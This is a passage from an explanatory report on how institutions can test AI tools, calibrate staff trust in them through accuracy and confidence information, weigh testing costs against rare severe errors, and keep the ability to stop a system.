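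In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot despite its safeguards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state says it has met with the board to work through its concerns. The objection came from physicians worried about supervision, and no viral error seems to have prompted it.

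### Helping people use what the tests show

A good test helps little if the people who use the tool ignore the results. Researchers have tried several ways to match people's trust to a system's reliability, but some of these methods increase trust whether or not the system is reliable.

Explaining why a system makes mistakes can reassure people without showing that the system is reliable. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. A supplier who explains that a chatbot miscounts letters "because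 of tokenization" may similarly reassure a buyer without providing any evidence of how it performs on the buyer's tasks.

An institution can also let people change the output. In an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 288 people predicted high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept all the model's forecasts or none. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the 20. Those who could make these limited changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people mainly wanted some control.

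This worked because the model was worth using. Letting staff edit a bad tool's drafts might also make them like it more. Limiting changes makes more sense for a forecast than for a letter containing a false statement, which staff should be free to correct completely.

More specific information about accuracy looks more promising. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, with or without advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also learned its overall accuracy, a third saw its confidence in each answer, and a fourth saw how accurate it was for similar people. Information about the AI's performance improved people's results. Those who saw its confidence or its accuracy for similar people were better at telling when to trust it, and accuracy for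 similar people seemed to help slightly more.

The experiment was demanding because the extra information was falsely reassuring for half of the AI's mistakes. But each group had only about 50 people, so the small advantage of one kind of information over another may not replicate.

Confidence labels help only if they are accurate. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at a 2026 AI conference, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but by only 2 points when the labels were misleading.

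Some of that gap may come from the puzzles, because every participant saw the same puzzle with the same label. Still, an 18-point difference is large enough to be a reason for caution about a model's self-reported confidence levels. An institution can make better labels from its acceptance test. The licensing office could show staff that the assistant was right on 99% of routine renewals and 90% of disputed ones, so they know which letters to read closely. Presenting the tool as a neutral "black box" instead of a humanlike assistant might also discourage staff from assuming that success on the disputed cases guarantees success on the easy ones.

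### Cost and the rare disaster

Testing takes time that a small institution may not have. If an expert needs ten minutes to mark each answer, 300 answers take 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500. Testing also delays the benefits of a good tool. The housing office's chatbot would spare 200 people a year a wrong answer, so if it turns out to be good, a three-month trial will have left about 50 more people with wrong answers. For a tool that suggests titles for internal newsletters, a morning of informal testing is enough.

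A more serious objection is that no affordable test will find errors that are both rare and severe. A tool that gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 tasks has a 97% chance of completing 300 trials without one. A housing office that uses the tool for 10,000 questions a year should expect one such answer a year, and a national service that uses it for 10 million should expect 1,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests would be enough for a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks safe and unsafe are equally likely. For a harm rate of 1%, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a harmful result. For 0.1%, the number is 9,204, and for 0.01% it is 92,097. Running 915 tests is well within reach of current practice, but 92,097 is not, since at ten minutes per answer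 they would take one full-time expert about nine years.

The objection holds for random testing, but rejecting AI doesn't remove the problem, because staff make rare, severe errors too, and few institutions have tested their staff on as many as 92,097 cases. An institution can instead look for the worst failures deliberately and make them less harmful. Testers can try to provoke dangerous answers. Ordinary software can block whole categories of action, as Utah's hard stops do, without depending on the AI's judgment. The institution can also leave irreversible decisions, such as evictions, to a person.

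An institution also has to be able to stop the system. HFS Research's *Turn AI trust from a leap of faith into a business discipline* describes a 2026 survey of 101 North American executives. In it, 59% said they could quickly detect when AI wasn't performing as expected, but only 23% said they could routinely stop it from taking the wrong action. The sample is small, and HFS worked with TCS, which sells IT services. But a buyer can easily check its own tool by switching it off during a quiet period and timing how long that takes.

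Viral failures can be useful because millions of users will find problems that 300 random trials would miss. An institution could keep a list of published failures that might affect its work and test each one, along with several variants, on every new version of its tool. It should report those results separately from the error rate, because the questions aren't a random sample.
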